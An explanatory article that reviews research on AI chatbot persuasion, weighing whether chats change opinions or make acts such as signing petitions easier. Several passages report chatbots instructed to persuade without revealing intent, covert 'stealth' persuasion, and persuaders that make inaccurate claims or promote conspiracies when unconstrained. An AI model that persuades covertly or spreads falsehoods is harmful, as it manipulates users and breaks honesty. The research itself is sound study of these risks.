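# Do AI persuaders work by making action easier or by changing minds?

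## Two ways a conversation can lead to an act

AI persuasion is the use of an artificial intelligence system, usually a chatbot built on a large language model, to change what people think or do. Most studies have measured changes in opinion by asking people for their view before and after they talk with a chatbot instructed to shift it. Since 2025, some researchers have also measured action by giving participants the chance to sign a real petition or donate real money after the chat. Chatbots were effective at changing both, but in the first experiments to compare the two, the conversations that shifted opinion most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. It is therefore unclear how a chatbot leads someone to act. It may change the person's mind, or it may make the act easier while leaving their opinion roughly the same.

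*Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) tested whether chatbots can get people to sign petitions. One of the ten petitions it used was "Seats in parliament should match how we vote", from the Electoral Reform Society, a British campaign group. Suppose a chatbot is discussing this petition with a woman who has no strong views on voting systems. It can argue that a party can win most of the seats with well under half of the votes, and that in a safe seat her own vote may count for very little. If the argument works, she comes to think reform is a good idea and signs for that reason. Or the chatbot can skip the case for reform, mention that the form only asks for a name and an email address, and give her the link. If she already half agreed, that may be enough to get her to sign.

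Real conversations mix the two, often within one message, and the signature at the end looks the same either way.

### Attitudes, intentions and acts

Researchers in this field mostly measure an *attitude* by asking how favourably a person rates a policy, cause or organisation, usually on a numbered scale. *Belief change* is a broader term for any shift in what a person thinks is true or good. Researchers detect it by comparing answers before and after a conversation, or between groups. For example, someone can learn a lot from a chatbot about how votes turn into seats and still rate electoral reform 4 out of 7, as before.

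An *intention* is a decision to do a particular thing. *The Intention–Behavior Gap* (Sheeran and Webb, 2016) describes it as a self-instruction, and *Theory of planned behavior* (Ajzen, 1991) treats it as an indication of how hard a person is willing to try. A *behavioural outcome* is something the person does in a study, such as signing a petition or giving up part of a bonus. Telling the researcher "I'd like to sign" and then closing the window without signing is not a behavioural outcome.

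Ajzen's theory is one of the most widely used accounts of how attitudes lead to acts. A favourable attitude, social pressure and a sense that the act is within one's power all strengthen the intention to act, and people carry out that intention so far as they have the time, money and skill. The attitude in this theory is towards the *act*, and the intention must be just as specific. To predict whether people will donate money to the Red Cross, a researcher should ask whether they intend to do exactly that, not whether they intend to help the Red Cross or to give money in general. Ratings of electoral reform don't meet that standard, because a person can give reform 7 out of 7 and still think online petitions are a waste of time. Under Ajzen's theory, we should therefore expect some mismatch between how people rate a cause and whether they sign a petition for it, with or without a chatbot.

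*Mobilisation* means getting people to act on a view they already hold, rather than winning over people who disagree. The woman with no strong views needs some winning over, while her neighbour, who has complained about the voting system for years but never signed anything, needs mobilising.

### How an experiment measures persuasion

The petition experiments illustrate the method. The researchers paid adults in the UK to take part. Participants first rated their support for a petition and for the organisation behind it, each on a seven-point scale. Software then randomly assigned them to one of two kinds of conversation. Most talked with an AI model that had been instructed to get them to sign without revealing that it was trying to persuade them. About a fifth had a control conversation with an AI about fluoride, recycling, antibiotics or artificial sweeteners. The chats ran for two to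 ten turns and took seven minutes on average. Afterwards, everyone gave both ratings again and had the chance to sign.

To sign, participants had to go to a separate web page, enter their first name, last name and email address, agree to receive updates from the organisation and click a button. They could drop out at any point, and Hackenburg and colleagues counted only those who finished. The form was the same after a persuasive chat as after a chat about sweeteners, so any effect of the persuasive chat on signing did not come from a shorter form.

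The experiments need a control group because some people would have signed anyway, and because people's ratings drift a little when they are asked the same question twice. The control group has a neutral chat, which takes about as long as the persuasive one and is just as novel. Participants are assigned to the chats at random, so the two groups should differ on average only in the persuasion. The *treatment effect* is the difference in outcome between them. If 30% sign after the persuasive chat and 20% after the neutral one, the effect is 10 *percentage points* (pp). In the larger of the two petition experiments, the estimated effect was 19.7 pp. This figure describes the group as a whole, so we can't tell which participants signed because of the chat.

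Studies of AI persuasion use "percentage points" (pp) for two different quantities. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had people mark their agreement with a political statement on a percentage scale, and defined the persuasive effect as the difference in average opinion between the treatment and control groups after the chat. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) used much the same measure to compare AI with human debaters and canvassers. An effect of 10 pp in these studies means that the average mark moved ten points along the scale. Everyone may have moved ten points, or half of them twenty, and possibly no opponent became a supporter. An effect of 10 pp on signing a petition means that ten more people in every hundred signed. Equal effects in pp therefore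 don't show that opinion and behaviour moved equally. The petition experiments measure changes in ratings in a third unit, the standard deviation of people's ratings before the chat.

### What "making it easier" can mean

In *The Campbell Paradigm as a Behavior-Predictive Reinterpretation of the Classical Tripartite Model*, Kaiser and Wilson (2019) count effort, time, money, personal sacrifice and the discomfort of breaking a social norm as costs of an act. Saying in a survey that one dislikes a presidential candidate costs almost nothing, whereas giving money to the candidate's opponent costs a fair amount. A chatbot could lower these costs in three ways that are easy to confuse.

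An AI assistant can make an act easier by doing part of the work, such as drafting a letter or filling in a form, whatever the person believes about the act. Small changes in effort can go with large differences in behaviour. Kaiser, Arnold and Otto (2014), in *Attitudes and Defaults Save Lives and Protect the Environment Jointly and Compensatorily*, discuss the best-known case, organ donation, where the work is only making a decision and posting a reply. About 10% of people become donors where they must sign up, and about 90% remain donors where they are enrolled unless they object. Kaiser and colleagues expect around 30% to agree when everyone has to send back a card with an answer.

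It can also help with a plan. The act takes as much effort as before, but the person no longer has to remember it or work out when and how to do it. According to Sheeran and Webb, people usually fail to start what they intend because they forget, miss a good moment, or don't settle on one of several ways to do it. Psychologists address this with if-then plans, which a chatbot can produce in a sentence ("if I sit down with my coffee, I will open the petition").

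A chatbot can also tell a person that an act is easier, or does more good, than they thought. This changes a belief about the act, but not the act itself or how readily the person remembers it. Bosnjak, Ajzen and Schmidt (2020), in *The Theory of Planned Behavior*, call beliefs about what will help or hinder an act *control beliefs*, and they distinguish the control people think they have from the control they actually have. According to Sheeran and Webb, people generally overestimate how hard things are to do, which gives a chatbot room to change these beliefs. Similarly, "Your £1 pays for such and such" is a factual claim about the good an act does, and a person who accepts it has changed their mind, even if their view of the charity stays the same.

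A conversation that never argues for the cause can still work entirely by changing beliefs about the act, so the two routes are not clean opposites. It seems sensible to draw the line between what the person thinks and what the person has to do. Saying "It only takes a minute" counts as belief change, because the claim can be false. A chatbot can misstate the length of a form or what a donation buys, and the person may sign or give because of the error. A form that arrives already filled in leaves the person less to do, whether or not anyone mentions it.

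Expected and actual effort also matter at different times. Expected effort largely determines whether someone starts, while actual effort determines whether they finish. Somebody who heard "one minute" may give up on the third page. The research that Sheeran and Webb review hints at this split. People are more likely to carry out an intention when the act really is easier, but their beliefs about its difficulty do not consistently make a difference at that stage. In Ajzen's theory, those beliefs have part of their effect earlier, when the person is forming the intention.

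### A threshold model

We cannot tell which route a chatbot used by counting signatures. To see why, let V be the value a person places on acting, which depends on how much they care about the cause, how much good they think one signature does, and how satisfied they would feel after signing. Let c be the effort of acting, measured in the same units. The person acts if V is greater than c.

People differ in V. Suppose that in some group V follows a normal distribution (the bell curve) with mean μ and standard deviation 1. The share of the group that acts is then

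share acting = P(V > c) = Φ(μ − c),

where Φ(x) is the proportion of a standard bell curve that lies below x. The mean and the cost enter this formula only through their difference. Raise everyone's V by 0.3, or lower c by 0.3, and μ − c grows by 0.3 in both cases. The share acting comes out identical.

Suppose c = 1. Supporters of the petition have a mean V of 0.8, just below c, and non-supporters have a mean V of −1.

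| Group | Change | Share acting before | Share acting after | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supporters | V up by 0.3 | 42.1% | 54.0% | 11.9 pp |
| Supporters | c down by 0.3 | 42.1% | 54.0% | 11.9 pp |
| Non-supporters | V up by 0.6 | 2.3% | 8.1% | 5.8 pp |
| Non-supporters | c down by 0.6 | 2.3% | 8.1% | 5.8 pp |

The non-supporters moved twice as far as the supporters but produced half as many extra acts, because a smaller share of them were close to the threshold. A small increase in V leads only people just below the threshold to act, and the bell curve is about seven times as high there for supporters as for non-supporters. To gain the same 11.9 percentage points among non-supporters, a persuader would have to raise their V by about 0.93.

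Non-supporters probably move further than supporters, at least on a rating scale, because people who already agree have less room to go up. Hackenburg and colleagues offer this as a partial explanation for a result in their contest between AI and human persuaders. AI's lead was 8.7 percentage points among people at the 25th percentile of initial agreement and 3.7 points among people at the 75th.

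Opinion can therefore change most among the people whose actions change least, even if only one mechanism is at work. In the petition experiments, ratings moved mainly among people who did not already support the petition, while signing rose mainly among people who did. This pattern does not show that arguments work on the first group and something else works on the second. Hackenburg and colleagues checked whether supporters' ratings had hit the top of the scale and found that this did not account for the pattern. But that check does not rule out the threshold explanation, which depends on how close people were to signing.

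The same logic can reverse a ranking of persuasion strategies. Suppose a population is half supporters and half non-supporters. One prompt makes the chatbot give many facts, which raises V by 0.6 among non-supporters and does nothing for supporters. Another raises V by 0.3 among supporters only. The fact-heavy prompt raises average V by more (0.3 against 0.15) but increases signing by less (2.9 pp against 6.0 pp). This reversal requires the prompts to differ in *whom* they move. If every prompt moved both groups in the same proportions, the one that raised V most would also bring in the most signatures. A persistent lack of correlation between opinion effects and signing effects would then count against a single mechanism, provided the ratings tracked V at all.

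Political scientists found something like this threshold in elections well before chatbots. In *Who Is Mobilized to Vote?*, Arceneaux and Nickerson (2009) proposed that door-to-door canvassers can mobilise only citizens who are close to indifferent between voting and staying at home, and that which citizens those are depends on general interest in the election. The results of 11 randomised field experiments fitted this idea. Canvassing raised turnout among habitual non-voters more in prominent elections than in quiet ones, presumably because a prominent election had already brought them close to indifference.

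Kaiser and colleagues have the closest published relative of the model itself. In their version acting is a matter of probability and the threshold is soft: the natural logarithm of the odds that a person acts equals the strength of the person's attitude minus the cost of the act,

ln(p / (1 − p)) = θ − δ.

Here too, only the difference between attitude (θ) and difficulty (δ) matters, so a strong attitude can make up for an act being hard, and an easy act can make up for a weak attitude. If we treat the organ-donation shares as a typical person's chances, going from 10% to 90% is a change of about 4.4 on this scale. A default makes this change by lowering δ. A campaign would need to raise θ by 4.4 to have the same effect.

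Most social psychologists, as Kaiser and colleagues concede, expect attitude and cost to interact rather than simply subtract, so that a cut in cost would matter more for some people than for others even on the scale of the formula. Economists similarly expect defaults to have little effect on people with strong preferences. In response, Kaiser and colleagues cite pooled data from 3,338 people in which environmental attitude predicted environmental behaviour about equally well for easy and hard acts (a correlation of 0.54). This is decent evidence, but it concerns acts such as recycling and leaves out those that fewer than 5% or more than 95% of people perform. It would therefore exclude the non-supporters in the example above, 2.3% of whom sign. Some of the disagreement may also be smaller than it seems, because even in a pure subtraction model, people with very strong preferences are so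 far from the threshold that they barely respond to a small change in cost.

### What would tell the routes apart

If a count of signatures is not enough to tell the two routes apart, we need other evidence. The threshold model also helps here, because the two routes differ in all their effects except the count.

The two routes differ in how much the signers care. Among the supporters in the example, those who sign before any persuasion have an average V of 1.73. Reducing the effort of signing by 0.3 lowers the average among signers to 1.54, because the newcomers did not care enough to sign before. Raising V by 0.3 instead adds the same number of names but increases the average to 1.84. If the extra signers were lukewarm, and stayed lukewarm after the chat, that would favour the explanation that the chat made signing easier.

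The two routes also differ in how they affect acts that the chatbot never mentioned. Suppose that the effort of writing to a member of parliament about electoral reform is 1.5, and that 24.2% of supporters would do it before the chat. If the chatbot has made them care more about reform, the same rise of 0.3 in V takes that share to 34.5%. If it has only made one petition easier to sign, writing the letter is no easier and the share stays at 24.2%. Such spillover would be good evidence that the chatbot changed minds about the cause. Its absence would be weaker evidence that the chatbot worked by making action easier, because a chatbot that convinced people that signing this particular petition was useful would not produce much spillover either.

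The effort an act takes also helps to distinguish the two routes. Practical help can hardly make a one-click act easier, so a chatbot that still raises the number of clicks has probably changed what people think. If a chatbot works by reducing effort, a finished draft should help more when writing one would take more work, and the benefit should disappear when experimenters remove the draft but keep the rest of the conversation the same. Plans should help most when hours or days pass between the chat and the chance to act, and least when the form is already on the screen.

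The evidence people cite most often, a rise in signing while ratings of the petition and the organisation stay flat, is also the easiest to misread. It counts against the simplest version of the belief route, in which the chatbot wins people over to the cause and they sign as a result. But it does not show that the chatbot actually made signing easier, because people may have come to believe that signing is quick, or that a few thousand more names might force a debate, and those ratings would not detect either belief. To detect such beliefs, a researcher has to ask people before and after the chat how long they expect signing to take and how much good they think it will do.

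## How AI changes beliefs

The best evidence that chatbots influence people by changing their minds comes from experiments on opinion. In most of them, the chatbots that gave people the most facts shifted opinion furthest. At the end, participants only had to rate their agreement, so a chatbot could not have succeeded by making an action easier.

### Facts compared with other tactics

The largest test is *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, in which Hackenburg and colleagues ran three experiments with 76,977 UK adults, 19 language models and 707 political statements. Participants rated a statement before and after discussing it with a model that argued for it. The chats averaged seven turns and nine minutes. The researchers randomly assigned each chat one of eight prompts. In the basic prompt, they only instructed the model to be as persuasive as possible. In the others,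 they specified a tactic, such as telling stories, recasting the argument in terms of the person's moral values, or deep canvassing, a patient, respectful style of conversation used by some door-to-door campaigners.

The most effective of the eight tactics was instructing the model to concentrate on facts and evidence. This information prompt moved opinion by 10.6 percentage points, compared with 8.3 for the basic prompt, which specified no tactic. The next-best tactic beat the basic prompt by 1.4 points, while moral reframing and deep canvassing did worse than the basic prompt.

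Personalisation, which many people had feared most, made little difference. The researchers gave some models the participant's first rating and written reasons for it, and trained others on data that included age, gender and party. Personalisation added 0.43 pp on average, and no version added more than 1 pp. Model size mattered more. Each tenfold increase in training computation was associated with a gain of 1.59 pp. At that rate, a developer would need nearly thirty times the computation to match the gain from switching to the information prompt.

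The researchers also counted *claim density*, the number of fact-checkable claims the AI made in a conversation. Across the eight prompts, each extra claim was associated with about 0.3 pp more persuasion. Claim density accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasive effect across all conditions. The researchers also trained a second model to predict which of a dozen or more draft replies would be most persuasive, and the chatbot sent that one. Among open-source models, this added 2.3 pp of persuasion, and the chosen replies contained more claims even though nobody had asked for facts.

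Experiments on voters gave similar results. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned people to talk with an AI that backed one of the two leading candidates in the 2024 US, 2025 Canadian or 2025 Polish election. The chats changed candidate preference more than video adverts typically do. Petrova (2025) reports in *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters with real and fabricated facts* that about six minutes of chat moved US participants nearly four points on a 100-point scale. The AI became less persuasive when Lin and colleagues forbade it to use facts and evidence.

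Forbidding a model to use facts, as that last test did, may make it worse at conversation in general, as Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) point out in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*. The loss of persuasion therefore need not come from the missing facts. An experiment on conspiracy theories partly answers this objection. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) had American believers discuss their theory with an AI that argued against it. The standard conversation lowered belief by 10.9 points out of 100. When the AI had to persuade without evidence or reasoning, belief fell by only 3.8 points, but this result is open to the same objection. When the researchers instead told the AI to inform people and not to persuade them, belief fell by 11.6 points. They detected no loss from removing the persuasive aim while keeping the facts, although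 the comparison could reliably detect only a loss of more than half the effect.

Much of the effect also remains without a conversation. In *Just the Facts*, a single tailored message had an estimated 79% of the effect of a conversation. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that neither tailoring nor interaction added much to a single generic message. Hackenburg and colleagues found conversation 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word text, but the text alone still moved opinion by 6 to 7 percentage points.

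### Evidence against the information account

Chen and colleagues offer the main counter-evidence. In two experiments with 19,145 participants and seven models from 2025, they found no overall advantage for an information prompt over a plain instruction to persuade, but the result depended on the model. In the second experiment, the information prompt raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's effect on the share of people supporting a policy from 17.4 to 20.3 percentage points, but cut GPT-5's from 20.4 to 11.0.

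A language model then scored 4,790 of the conversations for ten strategies. Calls to action, such as urging the participant to phone a state representative or sign a petition at a given link, had the strongest association with attitude change. A one-step higher score was associated with 0.38 points more movement on a five-point attitude scale. Citing sources and numbers had no detectable association with attitude change.

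This result more likely arose because the chatbot started suggesting things to do once the person had begun to agree than because practical help persuaded them. The outcome was a rating of the policy, and a link to a petition doesn't make it any easier to approve of a minimum wage. Chen and colleagues did not assign strategies at random, and they warn that a chatbot may adapt its strategy to how receptive someone is.

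The comparison of prompts was randomised, so it is harder to dismiss. It shows that telling a model to use facts does not reliably make it more persuasive. It is weaker evidence about whether facts persuade, because models with the plain prompt used them too. In the second experiment, the chatbots wrote a median of 757 words and the participants 68, so the chatbots had room to include plenty of information without any special instruction.

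### The contest with human experts

If chatbots are persuasive because they can produce so much information, they should beat even very good human persuaders, who have to think and type. Hackenburg and colleagues tested this in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. In the first three of the paper's four studies, participants discussed one of ten UK policy proposals by text, for a median of 14 minutes, without being told whether their partner was human. The AI models used the information prompt.

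| Human persuaders | Who they were | Their effect on attitudes | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 online survey workers | 4.7 pp | 8.2 pp |
| Selected laypeople | 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants | 7.2 pp | 5.6 pp |
| Elite debaters | 56 semi-finalists or better at major international competitions | 8.3 pp | 4.6 pp |
| Professional canvassers | 19 fundraisers with a median of about 10,000 career conversations | 6.9 pp | 5.9 pp |

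The AI was more persuasive than the debaters, even though they chose the proposals they expected to argue best, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for a top prize of £1,000. In the first two studies, no individual human had an estimated effect as large as the AI's average. The AI also changed some people's minds rather than only strengthening views they already held. Among participants who began by opposing a proposal, 48% supported it after talking with AI, compared with 24% to 34% for the different groups of humans.

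For the second study, 43 debaters came back for about eight hours of coaching. They could chat with the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions, see how far each of their conversations had moved the other person, and look up what the AI would have written at any point. They then made 54% more factual claims per conversation, but their gain in persuasiveness (1.0 pp) was too small to distinguish from chance. The AI still led by 4.1 pp.

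### Slowing the AI down

The second study also made some of the AI models wait about 92 seconds before each reply and keep their messages to about the length of a debater's. Without these limits, the AI replied in under a second and wrote 294 words per message, while debaters took a minute and a half and wrote about 54 words. The restricted AI made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37, and its persuasive effect fell by 4.2 pp. Its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, with an estimated difference of 0.0 pp (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6).

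A comparison between groups of persuaders supports the same conclusion. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders in the first two studies, average claim density closely predicted average attitude change (R² = 0.89, meaning that a linear fit on claim density accounts for 89% of the variation in attitude change between groups).

The speed test is stronger evidence than this fit. Participants were randomly assigned to the fast or the slow AI, so the constraint must have caused the drop in persuasion, but the 13 groups' claim densities were not randomly assigned. Debaters differ from survey workers in knowledge, fluency and practice as well as in how many facts they mention, and any of these differences could produce a straight line. The 0.89 figure also describes group averages, which hide most of the variation between individuals, so it does not mean that claim density explains 89% of why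 a given person changed their mind. The equally close fit among the human groups rests on only four points. In individual conversations, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of words did, and AI had no clear advantage over humans once the analysis adjusted for the number of claims. But persuaders may also be able to make more claims when the other person is interested and keeps talking.

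The speed test changed several things at once, because the slowed AI wrote fewer words, made fewer claims and kept people waiting. No group received long messages slowly or short ones instantly, so the experiment can't separate the effects of these changes. When participants rated their partner, scores for strength of argument and for how much they had learned fell most, by about 11.8 points each, which fits the information account. But participants also felt less understood, enjoyed the chat less and rated the slowed AI as 7.5 points more human-like.

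*From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which every participant talked with a language model but some believed it was a person. Those who knew they were talking with an AI argued back less and were persuaded more, apparently because they saw little point in trying to persuade a machine. A slow AI that seems human may therefore provoke more resistance, and this alone could remove part of its advantage over real humans.

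The claim counts don't fully match the results either. The reported gain from coaching implies that the debaters went from about three claims per conversation to between four and five. The slowed AI made about 12 but was no more persuasive than the coached debaters. Either the debaters chose their claims well or something other than the number of claims helped them.

*Just the Facts* partly tests the effect of length without delay. When Costello and colleagues told the AI to be brief, it wrote half as many words and made 17.7 claims per conversation instead of 26.2. At 0.3 points per claim, the rate in the *Levers* experiments, this should have reduced belief change by about 2.5 points. Instead, belief fell an estimated 2.7 points further than in the standard conversation, and the 95% interval excludes a reduction in belief change of more than 1.5 points. But the two settings differ. The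 conspiracy believers in *Just the Facts* had already told the AI which evidence convinced them, and a few facts that answer that evidence may persuade them more than a long list. The number of claims may matter most when the persuader doesn't know the other person's reasons.

### Whether the claims have to be true

In the contest with human experts, inaccurate claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones. Participants also seemed unable to tell them apart. The share of a partner's claims that were false barely correlated (0.05) with participants' feeling that the partner had lied or made things up.

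In the *Levers* experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to use fabricated information. It made more false claims but was no more persuasive. Falsehoods seem to be a by-product of trying to say a lot. Under the information prompt, 62% of the claims made by the March 2025 version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78% under other prompts.

Having to tell the truth limits a persuader when the position is false. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, asked 3,996 Americans to discuss with an AI a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. An AI that was free to lie could raise belief in the theory as well as lower it. When the researchers told it to give only accurate information, it became far worse at promoting the theory. An ordinary policy question has true facts on either side, so a truthful persuader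 is unlikely to run out of them.

Beliefs can change in ways other than learning. Hackenburg and colleagues list three reasons why making more claims might be more persuasive, but they can't tell from their data which is right. Each claim may add a little, or a longer list may be more likely to include the one argument a person finds convincing. People may also take the number of arguments as a sign that the case is strong, and so change their minds without weighing any of them.

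### How long the change lasts

In September 2026, a follow-up to the expert contest collected new ratings from 2,782 people in the first three studies, five to ten months after their conversations. Among these people, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 pp immediately after the chat to 1.9 pp. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 pp to 0.4 pp, which is indistinguishable from zero. Earlier follow-ups in the *Levers* experiments found that 36% to 42% of the effect remained after one month.

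The remaining 1.9 pp is small, but it is evidence that some of the change was real, because someone who moved the slider to please the researchers would have little reason to keep it there most of a year later. Psychologists also expect opinions to fade faster when people adopt them without much thought, and AI's effect did not fade faster than that of the slower human persuaders. However, the follow-up was not in the study's original plan. An effect that shrinks by about six-sevenths will also matter much more for something people do right after the chat than for a vote the next year.

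Few people spend 15 minutes debating a chatbot outside a survey. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) reports an experiment closer to ordinary use, in which 3,160 people were randomly assigned to three groups. The first used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The second used an unmodified chatbot, and the third used the unmodified chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert argument shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation shifted them by 0.36. These shifts correspond to 1 and 21 percentage points on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The 21-point figure is a change in the share of people, so it is not comparable with the 12.9 above.

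The single conversation may have been so much stronger because it contained more argument. An openly persuasive chat is about the policy from start to finish, while a covert persuader has to wait for someone to mention it. This would fit the information account, but the two conditions differ in too many ways to confirm it. Openness itself is unlikely to be the reason. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found that telling people about the AI's persuasive intent reduced its effect on each of the 60 UK policy issues it covers, by an estimated 2 points or more. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, since a chatbot can't force anyone into a debate.

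### Ratings are not acts

All these effects are changes in what people reported thinking. The expert contest used the average of three ratings from 0 to 100. Lin and colleagues also asked how likely people were to vote and whom they would choose, but answers given before an election show at most what people intend to do. Hackenburg and colleagues added a fourth study with real donations because, in the petition experiments, information-heavy conversations were not especially good at getting signatures, even though they were very good at changing opinions.

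*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* gives another reason not to infer behaviour from belief. Participants talked with an AI that argued for or against a conspiracy theory, then wrote mock social media posts. Both kinds of conversation changed beliefs substantially, but arguing against the theory had a large effect on the posts, while arguing for it had little.

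## Why intentions fail and what if-then plans do

A chatbot can convince someone to do something without getting them to do it. Psychologists have studied this gap for decades, mostly in health, where people mean to exercise, attend a cancer screening or take their tablets, and then don't. Their experiments show roughly how much changing people's minds changes their behaviour. The same research led to if-then plans, which are meant to help people act without further persuasion.

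### How large the gap is

In most studies of the intention–behaviour gap, researchers ask people what they intend to do and later record what they did. Sheeran and Webb report an average correlation of 0.53 across 422 such studies, where 0 would mean that intentions don't help predict behaviour and 1 would mean that they predict it perfectly. At 0.53, intentions account for 28% of the variation in behaviour. Conner and Norman (2025), in *Attitudes, intentions and behavior change*, report a lower average of 0.42 from a different set of meta-analyses (statistical analyses that pool many studies). They report a correlation of 0.30 between attitudes and behaviour.

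These correlations probably overstate how much a persuader can change behaviour by changing intentions or attitudes. Someone who runs every Sunday will intend to run next Sunday and will very likely do it, whether or not the intention has any effect. Once Conner and Norman take past behaviour into account, the correlation falls to 0.22 for intentions and 0.14 for attitudes.

Experiments are a better guide, because researchers change some people's intentions and then compare their behaviour with that of a control group. *Effect sizes* from such experiments usually come as *d*, the difference between the groups in units of the ordinary spread between people:

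d = (average of treatment group − average of control group) / standard deviation within the groups.

By convention, a d of 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. For a yes-or-no act, the threshold model from earlier treats d as the number of standard deviations the whole bell curve moves towards or past the threshold. If half the control group acts, an effect of 0.36 means that 64% of the treatment group acts. If only 10% of the control group acts, the same effect means that about 18% of the treatment group does.

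The figure of 0.36 comes from *Does changing behavioral intentions engender behavior change?* (2006), a meta-analysis of 47 randomised experiments that had succeeded in changing intentions. On average they changed intentions by d = 0.66 and behaviour by d = 0.36, so behaviour changed roughly half as much as intentions. The proportion seems to be smaller for exercise. In 11 experiments that Conner and Norman describe, intentions to be physically active rose by 0.45 and activity by only 0.15.

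The meta-analysis included only experiments with a statistically significant change in intention, 47 in all. That selection favours studies in which chance exaggerated the change, so the true loss may be smaller. But it may also be larger. In 15 other experiments, behaviour changed by 0.20 even though intentions hardly moved (0.07), so some of the 0.36 may have come from something other than intention, such as greater confidence or a useful tip that came with the persuasion.

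There is also good evidence that changing minds can change behaviour. Conner and Norman also describe a meta-analysis of 87 interventions that changed people's attitudes, by 0.47 on average. Behaviour changed by a respectable 0.38. But this research mostly measures attitudes towards doing something, such as exercising regularly. Ajzen's theory suggests that improving people's opinion of a cause may lead to fewer acts than improving their opinion of the act itself.

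### The people who mean to act and don't

People may intend to act and not do it, or act without having intended to. *Implementation intentions* (Prestwich, Sheeran and colleagues, 2015) reports how often each happened in studies of exercise, condom use and cancer screening. The percentages below are medians across studies, and each row adds up to 100%.

| | Acted | Did not act |
|---|---|---|
| Intended to act | 53% (inclined actors) | 47% (inclined abstainers) |
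| Did not intend to act | 7% (disinclined actors) | 93% (disinclined abstainers) |

Nearly half of the people who intended to act did not, while very few people acted without intending to. In a group where half intend to act, *inclined abstainers* (people who intend to act but don't) would make up 87% of the people whose behavior doesn't match their intentions. They would be the majority of these mismatches in any group where more than about 13% intend to act.

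The asymmetry matters for a persuader with limited time. On these figures, if they persuade someone who had no intention of acting, there is about an even chance that the person will act. Someone who already intends to act doesn't need persuading, but still has a 47% chance of doing nothing without help.

People often fail to act on their intentions for mundane reasons, such as forgetting. In one experiment that Sheeran and Webb describe, 8% of healthy young participants forgot an intention they had formed only five seconds earlier, and 24% forgot when their attention was divided. Over longer periods, 70% of women who had meant to examine their breasts for signs of cancer, but hadn't, told researchers that they forgot. The true share may be lower, because "I forgot" is a comfortable explanation to give.

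People also miss opportunities to act, especially when the opportunities are brief or rare, or when the act needs preparation. For example, someone who firmly intends to use a condom needs to have bought one beforehand. Others have second thoughts when the time comes, because they were ambivalent all along or because something more tempting is in front of them. Most intentions also compete with other goals. Among people who had intended to exercise but didn't, 45% said they were too busy.

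Some of these people dropped their intention rather than failing to carry it out. In one study cited by Conner and Norman, intentions correlated with behaviour at 0.60 among people whose intentions were relatively stable, and at 0.27 among those whose intentions were less stable. Asking people about their intentions once, weeks beforehand, can't show whether those who didn't act forgot or changed their minds. Jekauc et al. (2025) therefore argue for following the same people closely, with repeated measurements in daily life.

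An intention that a chatbot has just produced may be unstable. In the contest with human experts, most of the AI's effect on opinion had faded five to ten months later. If intentions fade in the same way, a person who signs up for something months ahead may no longer want to do it when the day comes. In that case, reminders wouldn't close a gap between intention and action, because the intention would be gone.

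### How an if-then plan works

Suppose a man intends to vote on Thursday but has not thought about when he will go. On the day, he will have to notice a good moment, remember that he wanted to vote, and decide to go then rather than later. An if-then plan settles these matters in advance: "If I leave the office on Thursday, I will walk straight to the polling station." Psychologists attribute the plan's effect to two changes in how he responds that day.

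The first is that he notices the cue more easily. In a coupon experiment that Prestwich and colleagues describe, participants had to collect a coupon later from a nearby room. Half planned how they would collect it, and the other half planned how they would spend it, which gave them a plan that was not useful for remembering the errand. Everyone then did a seemingly unrelated task that involved recognising words as quickly as possible. People who had planned the collection were faster at words connected with the route, such as "corridor". 80% of them went on to collect the coupon, compared with 50% of the others, and how quickly people recognised the words statistically accounted for the difference.

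People with an if-then plan also start the planned response with less deliberation. A later version of the coupon experiment flashed a word for the location just before the word "collect", too briefly for participants to see it consciously. The researchers used reaction times to estimate how strongly people associated the place with the action. The association was stronger among people with an if-then plan, and 64% of them collected the coupon, compared with 39% of those who only intended to. Both how readily people noticed the cue and how strongly they linked it to the action helped explain the difference.

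Because the response needs little thought, plans can help people who have little attention to spare. Prestwich and colleagues report that planning when and how to write a CV made heroin addicts more likely to finish it by the deadline, even during withdrawal. Patients who had planned how to resume everyday activities after a joint replacement were active again two and a half weeks sooner, on average, than patients who had not.

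Good evidence suggests that plans don't work simply by making people keener, which would be a form of persuasion. Prestwich and colleagues found that forming plans changed the strength of people's intentions by only 0.10 across 13 studies, and changed their confidence that they could succeed by the same amount across nine studies. Plans also worked among people who had already given their intention the highest possible rating.

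The answer is less complete when a person makes a plan in front of someone else. In *Beyond good intentions*, a review of research on planning prompts, Rogers, Milkman and colleagues point out that people feel uncomfortable breaking an explicit commitment, and that telling a friend about a plan adds social pressure. When a chatbot asks "What time will you do it?", part of the effect may come from the user's sense of having made a promise.

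### Why plans should help only people who already intend to act

An if-then plan specifies when and how to pursue a goal, but it does not make a person want to pursue it. Someone who thinks a petition is pointless can recite "If I sit down with my coffee, I will sign it" and still feel no urge to sign when they sit down.

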